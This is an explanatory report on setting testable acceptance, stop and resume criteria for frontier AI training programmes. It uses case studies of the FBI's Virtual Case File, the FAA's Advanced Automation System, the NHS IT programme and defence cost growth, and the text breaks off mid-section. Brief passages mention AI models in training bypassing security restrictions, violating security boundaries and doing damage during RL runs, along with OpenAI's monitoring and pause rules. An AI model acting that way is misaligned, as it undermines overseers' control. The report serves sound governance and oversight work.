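# Can frontier AI development programmes be given testable acceptance and stop criteria?

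## What acceptance and stop criteria are, and what a frontier AI programme has to decide

Acceptance and stop criteria are conditions that people set in advance to decide whether work on a system is finished, may continue or must stop. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused parts of its frontier training in 2026 (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and later resumed work. This raises the question of what standards an AI company uses to stop training and to start it again.

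### The stages of a programme

A frontier AI programme is a company's continuing effort to build its most capable models. It consists of many training runs and releases. A training run is one continuous process that produces or improves a model. A model passes through roughly four stages on its way to the public, and the company has to decide at the end of each whether to continue.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing and code. The resulting model has broad knowledge but hardly any training in how to behave. The company then decides whether to develop it further, and what tools and network access it may have in the next stage.

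In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model towards what scored well. Many of these tasks need a working computer, so an RL run can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. Models in development may also not have completed their safety training, as OpenAI noted in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. At the end of this stage, the company decides whether staff may use the model in their daily work. It can also decide to halt an RL run partway. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

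Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without public release. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before allowing this, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays records of real coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. At the end of internal deployment, the company decides whether to release the model.

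Releasing a model gives far more people access to it, and some of them will try to make it do harm. OpenAI runs more tests before release and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release, the company must still decide whether to keep the model available.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides a model's path into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Pretraining and RL both fall within research, so the first of these reviews comes after both. OpenAI does look for risks earlier. Its report to the OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, lists pretraining and post-training (the training that follows pretraining, including RL) among the stages OpenAI assesses. But a review at the end of research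 cannot protect anyone from a model that is dangerous to train. The RL documentation that OpenAI proposes would add a decision at the stage where that danger arises.

### Model, run and programme

A criterion for models may not suit training runs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI requires the safeguards before deployment for models that reach the level it calls High, and also during development for those that reach the level it calls Critical, even if it doesn't plan to release them. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

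That finding is about a model and does not settle which runs should halt. OpenAI had been working on that question separately since the first signs of Astra's abilities. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new security rules and could go ahead, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused.

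Training runs add a further complication because the model changes during the run. A test on Monday gives evidence about Monday's version, but by Friday the model may be more capable. So a criterion for a run has to specify how often to repeat the test.

Halting a run doesn't stop the programme, since the company can move its staff and computers to other work. A programme can also gradually exceed a limit that no single model breaches. AI companies often judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that total risk can then rise undetected. Suppose a company accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than the one before. After ten models, the risk can be about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every model passed. Catching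 this would take a criterion for the whole programme, measured against a fixed baseline. In a policy post, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", which is a programme-level question, but it has not yet supplied a criterion.

### From a goal to a requirement

The vocabulary for writing criteria comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of turning what people want into statements that someone can check. Suppose a bank is replacing its payment system, and its managers ask that "payments are handled quickly".

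This is a goal, a statement of what someone wants, which may be too vague to check. A developer who thinks four seconds is quick and a manager who thinks it is slow have both read the sentence correctly. When the bank instead writes "99% of payments clear within two seconds at 500 payments a second", it has a requirement, a statement of what a system must do or be, written so that someone can check it. The International Council on Systems Engineering's guide to writing requirements (INCOSE, 2023) makes a similar distinction between a need, which is an agreed expectation, and a requirement, which is an agreed obligation.

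Each figure prevents a dispute. The two-second limit defines "quickly". The 99% threshold allows for some slow payments. At 500 a second, the system handles 1.8 million payments in an hour, and 18,000 of them may take longer than two seconds. An average would be a poor substitute, because if 97% of payments cleared in a tenth of a second and the other 3% took a minute, the average would still be under two seconds. The bank needs the 500 figure because a system that is fast at three in the morning may be slow on payday.

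An acceptance test is the procedure that produces the result. Here the engineers might send simulated payments at the stated rate for an hour and time each one from the customer's instruction to the bank's confirmation. The acceptance criterion is the condition, set before the test, that the result must meet for the bank to accept the work or let it move to the next stage.

Verification checks that the system meets its written requirement, as the hour of simulated payments does. Validation checks that the requirement captures what people wanted. A system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose nearly all of the slow 1% are payments abroad. Customers who send money to relatives overseas then wait every time, even though the system passed its test. INCOSE associates verification with the question "Did we build it right?" and validation with "Did we build the right thing?" IEEE (2008), a professional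 body for engineers, treated both as part of testing in its standard for test documentation, which it has since replaced.

Once the bank approves the requirements, together with a cost and a schedule, the approved version becomes the baseline against which it measures later changes. *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the ISO/IEC/IEEE requirements standard that engineers know as 29148, specifies in its definition that a baseline is fixed at a specific time. This matters most when the results disappoint. If the developers can only manage 2.6 seconds and the bank rewrites the requirement as three, the file would show only a pass if there were no baseline, but anyone who compares the new text with the baseline can see that the bank lowered its standard.

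### Four kinds of criterion

"Acceptance" can mean deciding that work is finished or that it is safe enough to proceed. When a system ordered by a bank meets the criterion for being finished, the bank signs, pays the supplier and closes the project. A system that meets the criterion for being safe enough to proceed only moves to its next stage, perhaps a trial with a thousand customers, and may still be far from finished. Frontier AI programmes repeatedly have to decide whether to proceed. A single model is finished, in a sense, when the company releases it, but the programme moves on to the next model and can continue for years without the company writing down what would complete it.

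A stop criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that, if met, obliges someone to halt a run, a release or a programme. Failing an acceptance test does not by itself require a halt. If only 98.5% of payments clear in time, the bank withholds its acceptance and the developers keep working, but someone has to switch the system off if it starts charging customers twice.

OpenAI has published one fairly exact stop rule. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". This burden of proof is important because it makes pausing the default when the teams are still unsure. If they had to prove a violation first, the activity would continue despite the same uncertainty.

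A resume criterion is a condition that must hold before halted work may start again. The bank cannot use the absence of double charges as its resume criterion, because switching the system off ends them without revealing their cause. A better condition would be that the engineers have found and repaired the fault, and that the repaired system has run for a day at full load without a double charge. An equivalent for AI training is harder to write. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August 2026 so that it could "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", alignment being the work of making AI systems behave as intended. That wording doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

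Software testers already keep these decisions apart. *A Standard Organization of an Analysis and Test Plan*, a template for test plans, has one heading for pass/fail criteria and another for suspension and resumption criteria. It gives an excessive failure rate as an example of a reason to suspend. A plain-language version, the University of Otago's *IEEE Software Test Documentation, a summary*, has the planner write down when a test may be paused and what testers must do when it resumes. The precedent is limited, because suspending a test does not stop the project. An AI company needs to separate these decisions for training as well as for tests.

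### A yardstick for testable criteria

In the rest of this report, a criterion of any of these kinds is testable if it states a measure, a number, the test conditions, the consequence, and who decides by when. This definition combines elements of INCOSE's guide, the test-plan templates, and requirements standards such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, none of which sets it out in this form.

This report takes its requirement for a measure and a number from INCOSE, which asks writers for specific measurable targets and a range of values for each quantity. INCOSE warns against words such as "sufficient", "adequate" and "reasonable", and against escape clauses such as "where possible". OpenAI's demand in its *Preparedness Framework* that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk would not meet this guidance. Older industries do set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation,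 the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That figure limits the chance of a stated harm, whereas capability thresholds, the usual tool in frontier AI, use what a model can do as a proxy for the harm.

Test conditions matter because the same score can be good enough for one use and dangerous in another. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that picks out photographs containing stop signs. Given 1,000 photographs, 200 of which contain a stop sign, it returns 400, and 190 of those are right. It has found 95% of the photographs with stop signs, but more than half of what it returned is wrong. This is useful for collecting pictures to train another system, because a person has to check only 400 photographs instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody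 has time to check, and false alarms make the car stop suddenly in traffic. Berry concludes that a specification for an AI has to include its context of use as well as the measures and their acceptable values.

The consequence comes from the test-plan templates, in which a result leads to a pass, a fail or a suspension. Much of the last part comes from INCOSE, which counts a requirement as verifiable if someone can verify it "to the approving authority's satisfaction". This presupposes that such an authority exists. INCOSE also tells writers to make the responsible party the subject of the sentence and to avoid vague timing words like "eventually" and "once".

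Berry asks what should happen if one measure just misses its threshold while all the others beat theirs. He answers that the decision will involve engineering judgement and will not be a simple yes or no. This seems right, and it is a good reason for the yardstick to name a decision-maker. Fixing numbers in advance leaves less to judgement, but somebody still has to judge the rest. The yardstick includes a deadline because leaving a question undecided tends to favour whatever is already happening, which in a training programme usually means that the run continues.

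The yardstick is a check on form. A criterion can have all five parts and still measure the wrong thing, as the overseas payments did, and only validation will find that out. With that limit in mind, the bank's acceptance criterion might look like this:

| Part | Payments example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of payments that clear within two seconds |
| Number | At least 99% |
| Test conditions | 500 simulated payments a second for one hour, on the machines the bank will use |
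| Consequence | Pass: a trial with 1,000 customers begins. Fail: the old system stays in use and the developers try again |
| Who decides, by when | The bank's head of operations, within two working days of the test |

The bank's original sentence had a measure, a number and part of the test conditions, which makes it better than most goals. But it didn't specify what would happen if the result was 98.7%, with the launch date announced and the supplier waiting to be paid.

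## How vaguely specified goals led large software programmes to fail

In December 2003 a contractor delivered new case management software on the agreed date to the FBI, which refused to accept it. The FBI spent another 15 months on repairs and revised plans before giving up. Official inquiries recorded in some detail the goals, warnings and costs of this programme and two others, the Advanced Automation System in American air traffic control and the National Programme for IT in the English health service. The FBI and the health service began with goals that nobody could check. The air traffic system had an extremely precise requirement and still ran into trouble, so putting a number on a goal does not guarantee success.

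### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In the early 2000s, FBI agents had to go through 12 screens to upload a single document to their case system, and some avoided the system altogether. In November 2000, Congress funded a three-year modernisation programme that became known as Trilogy. One of its general objectives was to let investigators "easily and rapidly find, present, and manipulate required information". The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), found that the FBI had no firm design baseline in the programme's first years. Under the original plan, managers wanted to get 80% of what was needed into the field quickly instead of 97% later, but without a settled list of what was needed, nobody could have worked out when the FBI had reached 80%.

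The contract left the same gap. Because the FBI wanted to move fast and had not defined its requirements, it agreed to reimburse the costs of its contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), and to pay a fee for good performance. SAIC only had to make its best effort. According to FBI managers, the contract had no specific completion milestones, decision reviews or penalties for lateness. In the National Research Council's *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004), a committee of outside experts reported that task orders gave prices to eight or nine significant figures, while the matching schedules had almost no deliverables or checkpoints.

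After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the FBI dropped its plan to put a web interface on its old case system and decided to build a new one, the Virtual Case File. By November 2002, FBI officials believed they had defined its requirements adequately. However, one project manager estimated that the scope of Trilogy, the modernisation programme that included the Virtual Case File, had grown by about 80% since the start. In February 2005, the Inspector General still listed the Virtual Case File as lacking final requirements.

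When the FBI rejected SAIC's first version in December 2003, it listed 17 problems that prevented the software's use. The staff working on them considered all 17 solved by 7 March 2004, but the FBI still could not deploy the system because work remained on security and records management. Outside engineers had meanwhile found 37 basic design flaws. For example, a backup server sat directly below the server it backed up, so a spilled can of soda could have disabled both. The FBI's list covered problems with one delivery, and solving them did not make the system acceptable. SAIC could have kept fixing the problems on such lists without either side knowing how many more lists would follow.

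The National Research Council's committee pointed out another missing criterion in May 2004. The FBI planned to move everyone from the old system to the new one at once, and the committee urged it not to do so without a validated plan for going back and "clear and measurable criteria" for when it could safely turn the old system off.

Within months of Trilogy's start, internal reviewers reported undocumented requirements and a baseline that had not been frozen. In October 2003 the Inspector General said the technical requirements were one of two factors that could affect the Virtual Case File's success, according to Nextgov's *FBI systems still need work, IG says* (2003). In January 2005 an FBI official said that SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The FBI ended the project that March. It had cost $170 million,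 about $51 million more than its first estimate.

The two inquiries gave advice that is hard to combine. The Inspector General recommended freezing the critical design requirements before starting another contract. The National Research Council's committee thought even experienced developers cannot foresee all of a system's requirements in detail, so it recommended building small prototypes and testing them with users. The committee's point applies at least as strongly to frontier AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it.

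Sentinel, the replacement that the FBI announced in March 2005, went badly in its early years. The Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls Over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006) covers only the start of the project. The FBI hired Lockheed Martin to build Sentinel in four phases. By August 2010 it had spent about $405 million of a $451 million budget and had delivered two of them. The FBI then took over the work itself and divided it into cycles of about two weeks. For each cycle the team chose a few things that a user should be able to do, built them, tested them and demonstrated the working software. The FBI could therefore accept the system in small steps, and a misunderstanding could waste weeks of work instead of years. The FBI put Sentinel into use across the bureau in July 2012.

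Lockheed Martin had also worked in stages, so dividing up the work did not guarantee success. Short cycles probably helped because the FBI could write criteria for each small piece of work just before building it, when it knew most about what it needed. But by then the FBI also had a decade of experience with the problem and more direct control over the engineers, and no inquiry can cleanly separate these effects.

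### The Advanced Automation System

The Advanced Automation System (AAS) was the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) plan to replace the computers and workstations that American air traffic controllers used. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986) that the FAA expected the system to merge control centres, make controllers more productive, cut operating costs and save fuel. GAO was already warning of technical risks.

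Dillingham (1998), in *Air Traffic Control*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that one AAS requirement was that the system malfunction for no more than three seconds a year. The requirement for the equipment then in use allowed two hours. Engineers express such a limit as availability, the share of time for which a system works. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so three seconds of failure corresponds to an availability of 0.9999999, or "seven nines".

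The requirement also defined failure carefully. Most radar and display commands needed a response in about one second, and the system counted as unavailable when more than one controller's position was waiting too long at once. It had a measure, a number and fairly clear conditions, far more than the FBI had. Yet the contractor's own engineers wrote in *Next generation air traffic control automation* (Debelack, Dehn and colleagues, 1995) that such requirements were "not easily attainable or verifiable". They explained that it is easy to verify that a system fails to meet them but difficult to verify that it meets them.

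The FAA's *Reliability, Maintainability, and Availability (RMA) Handbook* (2008) shows why some reliability targets are impractical to test. A system that breaks down for two hours once every 20 million hours has an availability of seven nines (99.99999%). As a rule of thumb, the handbook recommends testing for about ten times the required interval between failures. Here, that means 200 million hours, or nearly 23,000 years. Running the system at 20 centres at once would still take more than 1,100 years. A company that promised to keep some dangerous behaviour in an AI model equally rare would face a similar problem.

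The AAS contract dealt with the difficulty by letting the contractor exclude the downtime a defect had caused once it had corrected that defect. Debelack and colleagues thought the target was achievable only on this basis. The rule makes some sense because a repaired fault should not recur, but a system that kept failing for new reasons could still pass if engineers repaired each fault afterwards. A textbook chapter, *Requirements and Qualities*, also excludes some failures: it gives an availability target of 0.99999 for one segment of AAS but ignores any failure from which the system recovers within ten seconds.

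The three-second limit was expensive as well as hard to check. Restarting even a small piece of software would have used up too much of the three seconds, so the designers needed a second copy of every application program, loaded and ready on another processor. The FAA also planned to replace single consoles with double ones at some facilities, partly to meet the limit. When the FAA cut AAS back in 1994, it allowed the successor systems five minutes of malfunction a year, which was 100 times the earlier limit but still 24 times stricter than the requirement for the old equipment.

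The FAA also left other parts of AAS undecided. According to *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), another GAO testimony, it had not settled how the system would keep running during software upgrades, although it had discussed solutions estimated to cost $350 million. It also took a long time to define the electronic strips that would show controllers each flight's details. The FAA and IBM, the original contractor, disagreed about when the software would be ready for formal testing. In March 1994 IBM had almost 2,100 open reports of software problems and classed roughly 800 as serious enough that it would be prudent to fix them before testing. The FAA's manager for that segment thought only 400 had to be fixed first.

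The FAA introduced checkpoints, but they were much easier to meet than the contract's requirements. One checkpoint required IBM to run the software for 25 hours on 62 consoles, while the contract called for 210 consoles running continuously. IBM managed 49 hours. By April 1994 it had passed three of five checkpoints on time and a fourth two weeks late, but the segment they tested was about three years behind schedule. The FAA was also planning to accept the first part of that segment before testing some critical functions. Li recommended waiting, since the government would find it harder to make the contractor pay for repairs after accepting the system.

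GAO (1993) had reported the three-year delay a year earlier. The FAA had spent about $2.6 billion by May 1994, when it cancelled or scaled back four of the five segments, and Dillingham put the wasted part at $1.5 billion. In January 1998, the FAA formally accepted a simpler version of the controllers' workstations for its Seattle centre. That project was within budget and on schedule. The relaxed limit may have helped, but the FAA had also cut many of the new features.

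### The NHS National Programme for IT

The British government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), it aimed to reform how the National Health Service (NHS) in England used information, in order to improve services and the quality of care. This aim did not specify how to measure better care or how much improvement would justify an £11.4 billion programme.

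The plans for the electronic care records at the centre of the programme were more concrete. Each patient was to have a full record of their medical history and treatment, and a summary of key facts such as allergies. According to the National Audit Office's press notice, the systems were due by 2007, with all functions by 2010. But a hospital could install a records system and its doctors might still not find what they needed in it. A criterion closer to the aim might have been the share of emergency admissions in which a doctor could open the patient's record within a minute, measured at a few hospitals before the rest bought the system.

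In 2008 the National Audit Office reported that the original timescales had proved unachievable and that full deployment would probably take until 2014–15, four years late. It also concluded that the original vision was intact and still seemed feasible. Both judgements could be true, because a programme can miss its dates while its broad vision remains possible. The vision was therefore a poor guide to whether the government should continue the programme.

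By 2011 the auditors were much more negative. Public Finance's *Delayed NHS electronic records 'not value for money'* reported their finding that the £2.7 billion spent on care records had not been value for money, and that they had "no grounds for confidence" that the remaining £4.3 billion would be any different. In September 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. Total spending had reached about £6.4 billion by that March, though not all of this should be counted as a loss, since some parts of the programme were complete by 2008. These audits are weaker evidence about vague goals than the American inquiries. They show delay and poor value, but only the wording of the aim suggests that a criterion was missing.

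### How often software projects fail

Famous failures are poor evidence of how common failure is. The best-known figures on failure rates come from the Standish Group, an American research firm, which published its first CHAOS survey in 1994. The survey classed 16% of software projects as successful, meaning on time, on budget and with all the planned features. It classed 31% as cancelled and the rest as late, over budget or short of features. It reported an average cost overrun of 189%.

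Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, compared that average with other surveys, which typically found overruns of around a third. They criticised Standish for not explaining how it chose its projects or what it meant by an overrun. Standish had apparently asked executives for stories of failure, which would have skewed its sample towards unusually bad projects. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected to Standish's definition of success, which compares results with the original forecasts. A company can raise its success rate under that definition by padding its budgets, without running its projects any better. The 16% figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often projects fail.

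Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects for *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six overran by 200% on average. If both averages use the same measure, the other five-sixths must have come in slightly under budget on average. The main danger for a sponsor is therefore a small chance of a ruinous overrun rather than a typical one, and stopping early is most valuable in those few cases.

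A project can also fail without an extreme cost overrun. The part of Trilogy that became the Virtual Case File ran about 43% over its original budget of $119.2 million, far below the overruns in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's worst group, but the FBI never got a working case management system from it. Overrun figures also do not show whether a project's goals were vague, so they cannot establish whether vagueness causes failure.

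### What the inquiries can show about cause

The other half of Trilogy consisted of new computers and networks, which the FBI could count (22,251 workstations and 3,408 printers by the end of 2002, for example). It had the same sponsor, type of contract and disruption after September 11 as the software half, but the FBI finished it in April 2004, just ahead of the original target. In the final months the contractor also had a fixed deadline of 30 April, and would lose its award fee and pay half of any further costs if it missed it.

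This fits the idea that checkable requirements help, but does not prove it, because installing computers is easier than designing software that changes how thousands of people work. Even with countable goals, the hardware half cost about $100 million more than planned and missed the faster schedule that Congress had paid extra for.

The people involved also disagreed about the causes. FBI managers blamed the form of contract, which they felt had left the bureau at the contractors' mercy. Contractors advising the FBI told the Inspector General that weak government management was more of a problem than the contract's terms. The audit lists eight causes, including turnover among managers and unrealistic schedules. Inquiries like this can establish that a criterion was missing and trace some of what happened next, such as the 17 repairs that did not lead to acceptance, but they cannot show how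 the project would have gone with a better specification. Auditors also investigate troubled programmes more often than smooth ones, so programmes that began with equally vague goals and turned out well are probably under-represented.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In June 2004, nine months before the Virtual Case File ended, the National Research Council's committee wrote, according to the FBI, that the bureau's recent plans had reassured it. In the same letter, which the National Academies published, the committee noted that many challenges remained. An official reading the letter then could have found support for continuing or for stopping.

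The three-second limit may have seemed more reasonable in the 1980s than it does now. The FAA then planned to merge more than 200 facilities into 23, so a failure at a merged facility would have affected a much larger area. The agency also had some reason to trust its engineers. In the 1960s it had asked IBM for a system that would run for 10,000 hours between failures, using computers that each failed about every 1,000 hours, and the FAA and IBM had pioneered automatic recovery to make this possible.

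The case for stop criteria holds even if those warnings were not obvious. When the FBI rejected the software in December 2003, it knew that the delivery had failed, but it had not decided in advance how many repairs to allow or set a deadline for a working system. Such a limit would have forced a decision even while officials disagreed about the project's prospects. They might still have overridden it, since managers often have their own reasons to carry on, but they would have had to do so openly.

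## How changing requirements affect cost and delay in defence programmes

A programme's requirements can change even if they were clear at the start. Requirements volatility is the rate at which people add, drop or alter them after work has begun. American weapon programmes offer unusually good evidence about its effects, because the Department of Defense reports their costs against an approved baseline. Programmes whose requirements change tend to overrun by much more than others. It is hard to tell how much of the overrun the changes cause, since a programme in trouble is also more likely to change its requirements.

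### How one change spreads

Suppose an army orders an armoured vehicle and decides, two years into development, that it must survive a larger mine. Some of the finished design is now useless because a thicker floor doesn't fit the hull already drawn. The change then spreads through interfaces, the points where one part of a system depends on another. The extra weight calls for stronger brakes and a bigger engine, which adds more weight. The vehicle may end up too heavy for the aircraft the army planned to carry it in. The engineers must also repeat tests unrelated to mines. For example, they must measure the braking distance again, even though the braking requirement hasn't changed, because they tested a lighter vehicle.

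The change also affects how managers judge progress. If the engineers had finished 600 of 1,000 drawings, they were 60% done. If the new floor makes 150 of the finished drawings useless and adds 200 to the total, they have finished 450 of 1,200, or 37.5%. The managers will probably then approve a new baseline with a later finish and a higher cost, and the programme will be on schedule again when measured against that baseline.

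The E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a US Navy radar aircraft, had a similar problem with its drawings. GAO's 2008 *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* treats the release of 90% of drawings as evidence of a stable design. The Navy believed it had reached 90% at its design review. While fitting the parts together, its engineers found that the aircraft needed about 70% more drawings than the Navy had counted, so the true figure at the review had been 53%. No requirement had to change for the percentage to fall, but a change that adds drawings has the same effect.

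The Air Force had problems with interfaces when it put new electronics into its C-130 transport aircraft. It had not analysed the requirements properly at the outset and underestimated the wiring, harnesses and brackets by 400%. The expected contract price rose from $485 million to more than $2 billion.

Late changes usually cost more because there is more finished work to redo. Almost three-quarters of the 33 programmes that gave GAO the relevant data had, or expected to have, development work left after production began. A design change at that stage can mean rebuilding weapons that the military already has.

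### Measuring the effect

GAO surveyed 46 programmes for the same report, and 63% reported that their requirements had changed since development began. In these programmes, development costs had risen by an average of 72% over the first estimate, compared with 11% in programmes whose requirements had not changed.

GAO left one aircraft, the C-130J, out of the 72% average because its growth was so extreme. Including it raises the average to 210%. With roughly 29 programmes in the group, this implies that the C-130J's development costs had grown by something like 4,000%, if GAO took a simple average. A median would have described the typical programme better, because a single extreme case affects it much less.

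The comparison also covers only development costs. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, reports that buying weapons typically costs about five times as much as developing them. If the cost of buying the weapons stays the same, the 61-point gap between GAO's two groups equals only about ten percentage points of a programme's total cost.

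Researchers at RAND, which does much of its research for the US military, used official cost reports to estimate what caused cost growth in 35 mature programmes (Bolten, 2008, *Sources of weapon system cost growth*). Government decisions accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth. Changes in quantity contributed 22%, changes in requirements 13%, errors in cost estimates 10% and changes in schedule 9%.

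*Why System Costs Go Sky High* (2008), a news report on the study, described the 13% as the share of cases in which changed requirements led to cost growth. The figures make more sense as percentage points of growth over the original estimate. If they were shares of the total growth, the causes Bolten lists would leave about 40% of it unexplained. On the percentage-point reading, changed requirements would account for roughly a fifth of the growth.

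The larger figure for quantity may be misleading. NDIA (2014), an American defence industry association, published a presentation on the root causes of cost growth in six troubled programmes. All six had changed the quantity they planned to buy, but this was typically a symptom of another problem. For example, a government that finds an aircraft too expensive may buy fewer of them.

In *Failure is not an Option* (2017), Bogan, Kellermann and Percy, three Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, studied eight programmes that the Pentagon cancelled between 2001 and 2016. The Pentagon had spent more than $2 billion on each, and about $49 billion in total, without fielding a complete system. They identified a drastic change in what the military needed as a root cause in four cases, and poor control of technology development in six. They did not examine successful programmes, which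 may have had the same problems. They attributed all four changes in need largely to the September 11 attacks and the wars that followed, so the four cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Some of these programmes might have benefited from changing their requirements sooner. The Crusader was a heavy armoured gun for fighting Soviet forces in Europe. Its development was going adequately when the Pentagon decided it no longer needed such a weapon. The Crusader might have met every written requirement, and so passed verification, but still failed validation. Bogan and colleagues recommend checking every year or two that the original need still exists.

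### Optimistic baselines

McNicol blames much of the cost growth on the original baseline. For 156 completed programmes, McNicol compared the final cost per weapon with the baseline that officials approved at the start of full development, after adjusting for changes in quantity. Costs grew by an average of 42% in the 110 programmes that began when defence budgets were tight, and by 15% in the 46 that began when money was easier to get. The same pattern appeared in two budget cycles.

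McNicol's explanation is that competition for money when budgets are tight encourages optimistic cost estimates. A programme manager has a reason to promise a low cost, and officials trying to fit too many weapons into one budget have a reason to accept the promise. The overrun comes later, often when budgets recover and the programme can get the money it needed from the start.

For about 20 years, a Pentagon office kept records that separated deliberate changes in capability from what it called mistakes. Mistakes included unrealistic baselines, poor management and the cost of adjusting to outside events. McNicol used these records to divide the growth in cost per weapon:

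| When the programme began full development | Programmes | Growth from mistakes | Growth from deliberate changes | Total growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1970–1980, tight budgets | 42 | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| 1981–1986, generous budgets | 35 | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| 1987–1997, tight budgets | 46 | 21% | 10% | 31% |

The middle row does not add up exactly because of rounding. Deliberate changes added between 10 and 14 points in every period, while growth from mistakes varied from 4 to 24. Changing requirements therefore do little to explain why some periods were so much worse than others, but they do seem to add a fairly steady amount to costs. The range is close to Bolten's 13 points and to the 10 points implied by GAO's survey, although the three studies used different samples and methods. A reasonable guess is that changed requirements add about 10% to 15% to the total cost of an average major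 programme, and much more in a few.

McNicol does not count this part of the cost growth as a failure, because the military gets more capability for the extra money. When the Pentagon moved its Global Broadcast System to internet technology, the cost per unit rose but the system improved. By contrast, the cost of SBIRS-High, a missile-warning satellite programme, rose mainly because its baseline had been unrealistic, so the Pentagon paid more for the capability it had originally expected.

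A later paper, McNicol's *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2022), weakens the case that unrealistic baselines are the main cause of cost growth. It used a regression to estimate the separate effects of several factors. In programmes from lean years, unrealistic baselines accounted for about 12 of the 37 points of growth, and changes and errors after the start accounted for about 22. The paper's summary nevertheless describes unrealistic baselines as the largest source of cost growth. The regression explained only about a quarter of the variation between programmes, so these estimates are quite uncertain.

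High costs can also cause requirements to change. GAO counted reductions and deferments as changes, and a manager who is over budget may well drop a requirement to save money. The programme would then be counted as having both changed requirements and high costs, even though the high costs came first. Large and difficult programmes are also more likely to have both. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* found that six programmes with extreme cost growth were much larger and more complex than four with low growth. Enemies, technologies and budgets also have more time to change during a long programme. To separate these effects, researchers would need the date of each change and the cost forecast just before it, which these comparisons do not provide.

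### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the US Army's plan for a family of vehicles, robots and sensors linked by a network. The Army wanted the vehicles to be light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane. They would have less armour than a tank and would survive by detecting the enemy first. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, began the early design work with the Army in 2000.

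The Army entered full development in 2003 with immature technology and without a preliminary design review, in which engineers show that a design is feasible. It had also skipped an earlier review that would have compared alternatives and tested the cost estimates. The software requirements were poorly understood, and the expected amount of code nearly tripled. The system also had to work with about 50 others outside the programme, many still in development, according to Washington Technology's *GAO* (2009). If one of those fell short, the Army might have to redesign its own system or give up some capability.

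Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan changed what the Army needed. Roadside bombs could hit a vehicle before its crew had seen any enemy, so the vehicles needed more protection than the original concept allowed. Adding armour made them heavier and undermined the plan to carry them in a C-130. By 2009, the programme's estimated cost had risen from just under $90 billion to nearly $130 billion, and the Army had spent more than half of its planned development money.

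In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended cancelling the vehicles, arguing that their design did not reflect the lessons of the two wars. The Pentagon cancelled the programme that June. Bogan and colleagues put the sunk cost at $18.1 billion.

They list four root causes: the skipped review, repeated budget cuts by Congress, immature technology and the changed need. A stable requirement would have removed only one of them and left the Army with vehicles suited to the wrong kind of war. Money also influenced the timing of the cancellation. McNicol (2017), in *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations*, found that 32 of 58 cancellations since 1965 came in just 14 years of falling procurement budgets, including 2009.

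### The Constellation frigate

The US Navy tried to avoid this kind of trouble with its Constellation frigate by starting from an existing ship. In 2020, it chose a design by the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri that adapted the FREMM, a frigate already in service with the French and Italian navies.

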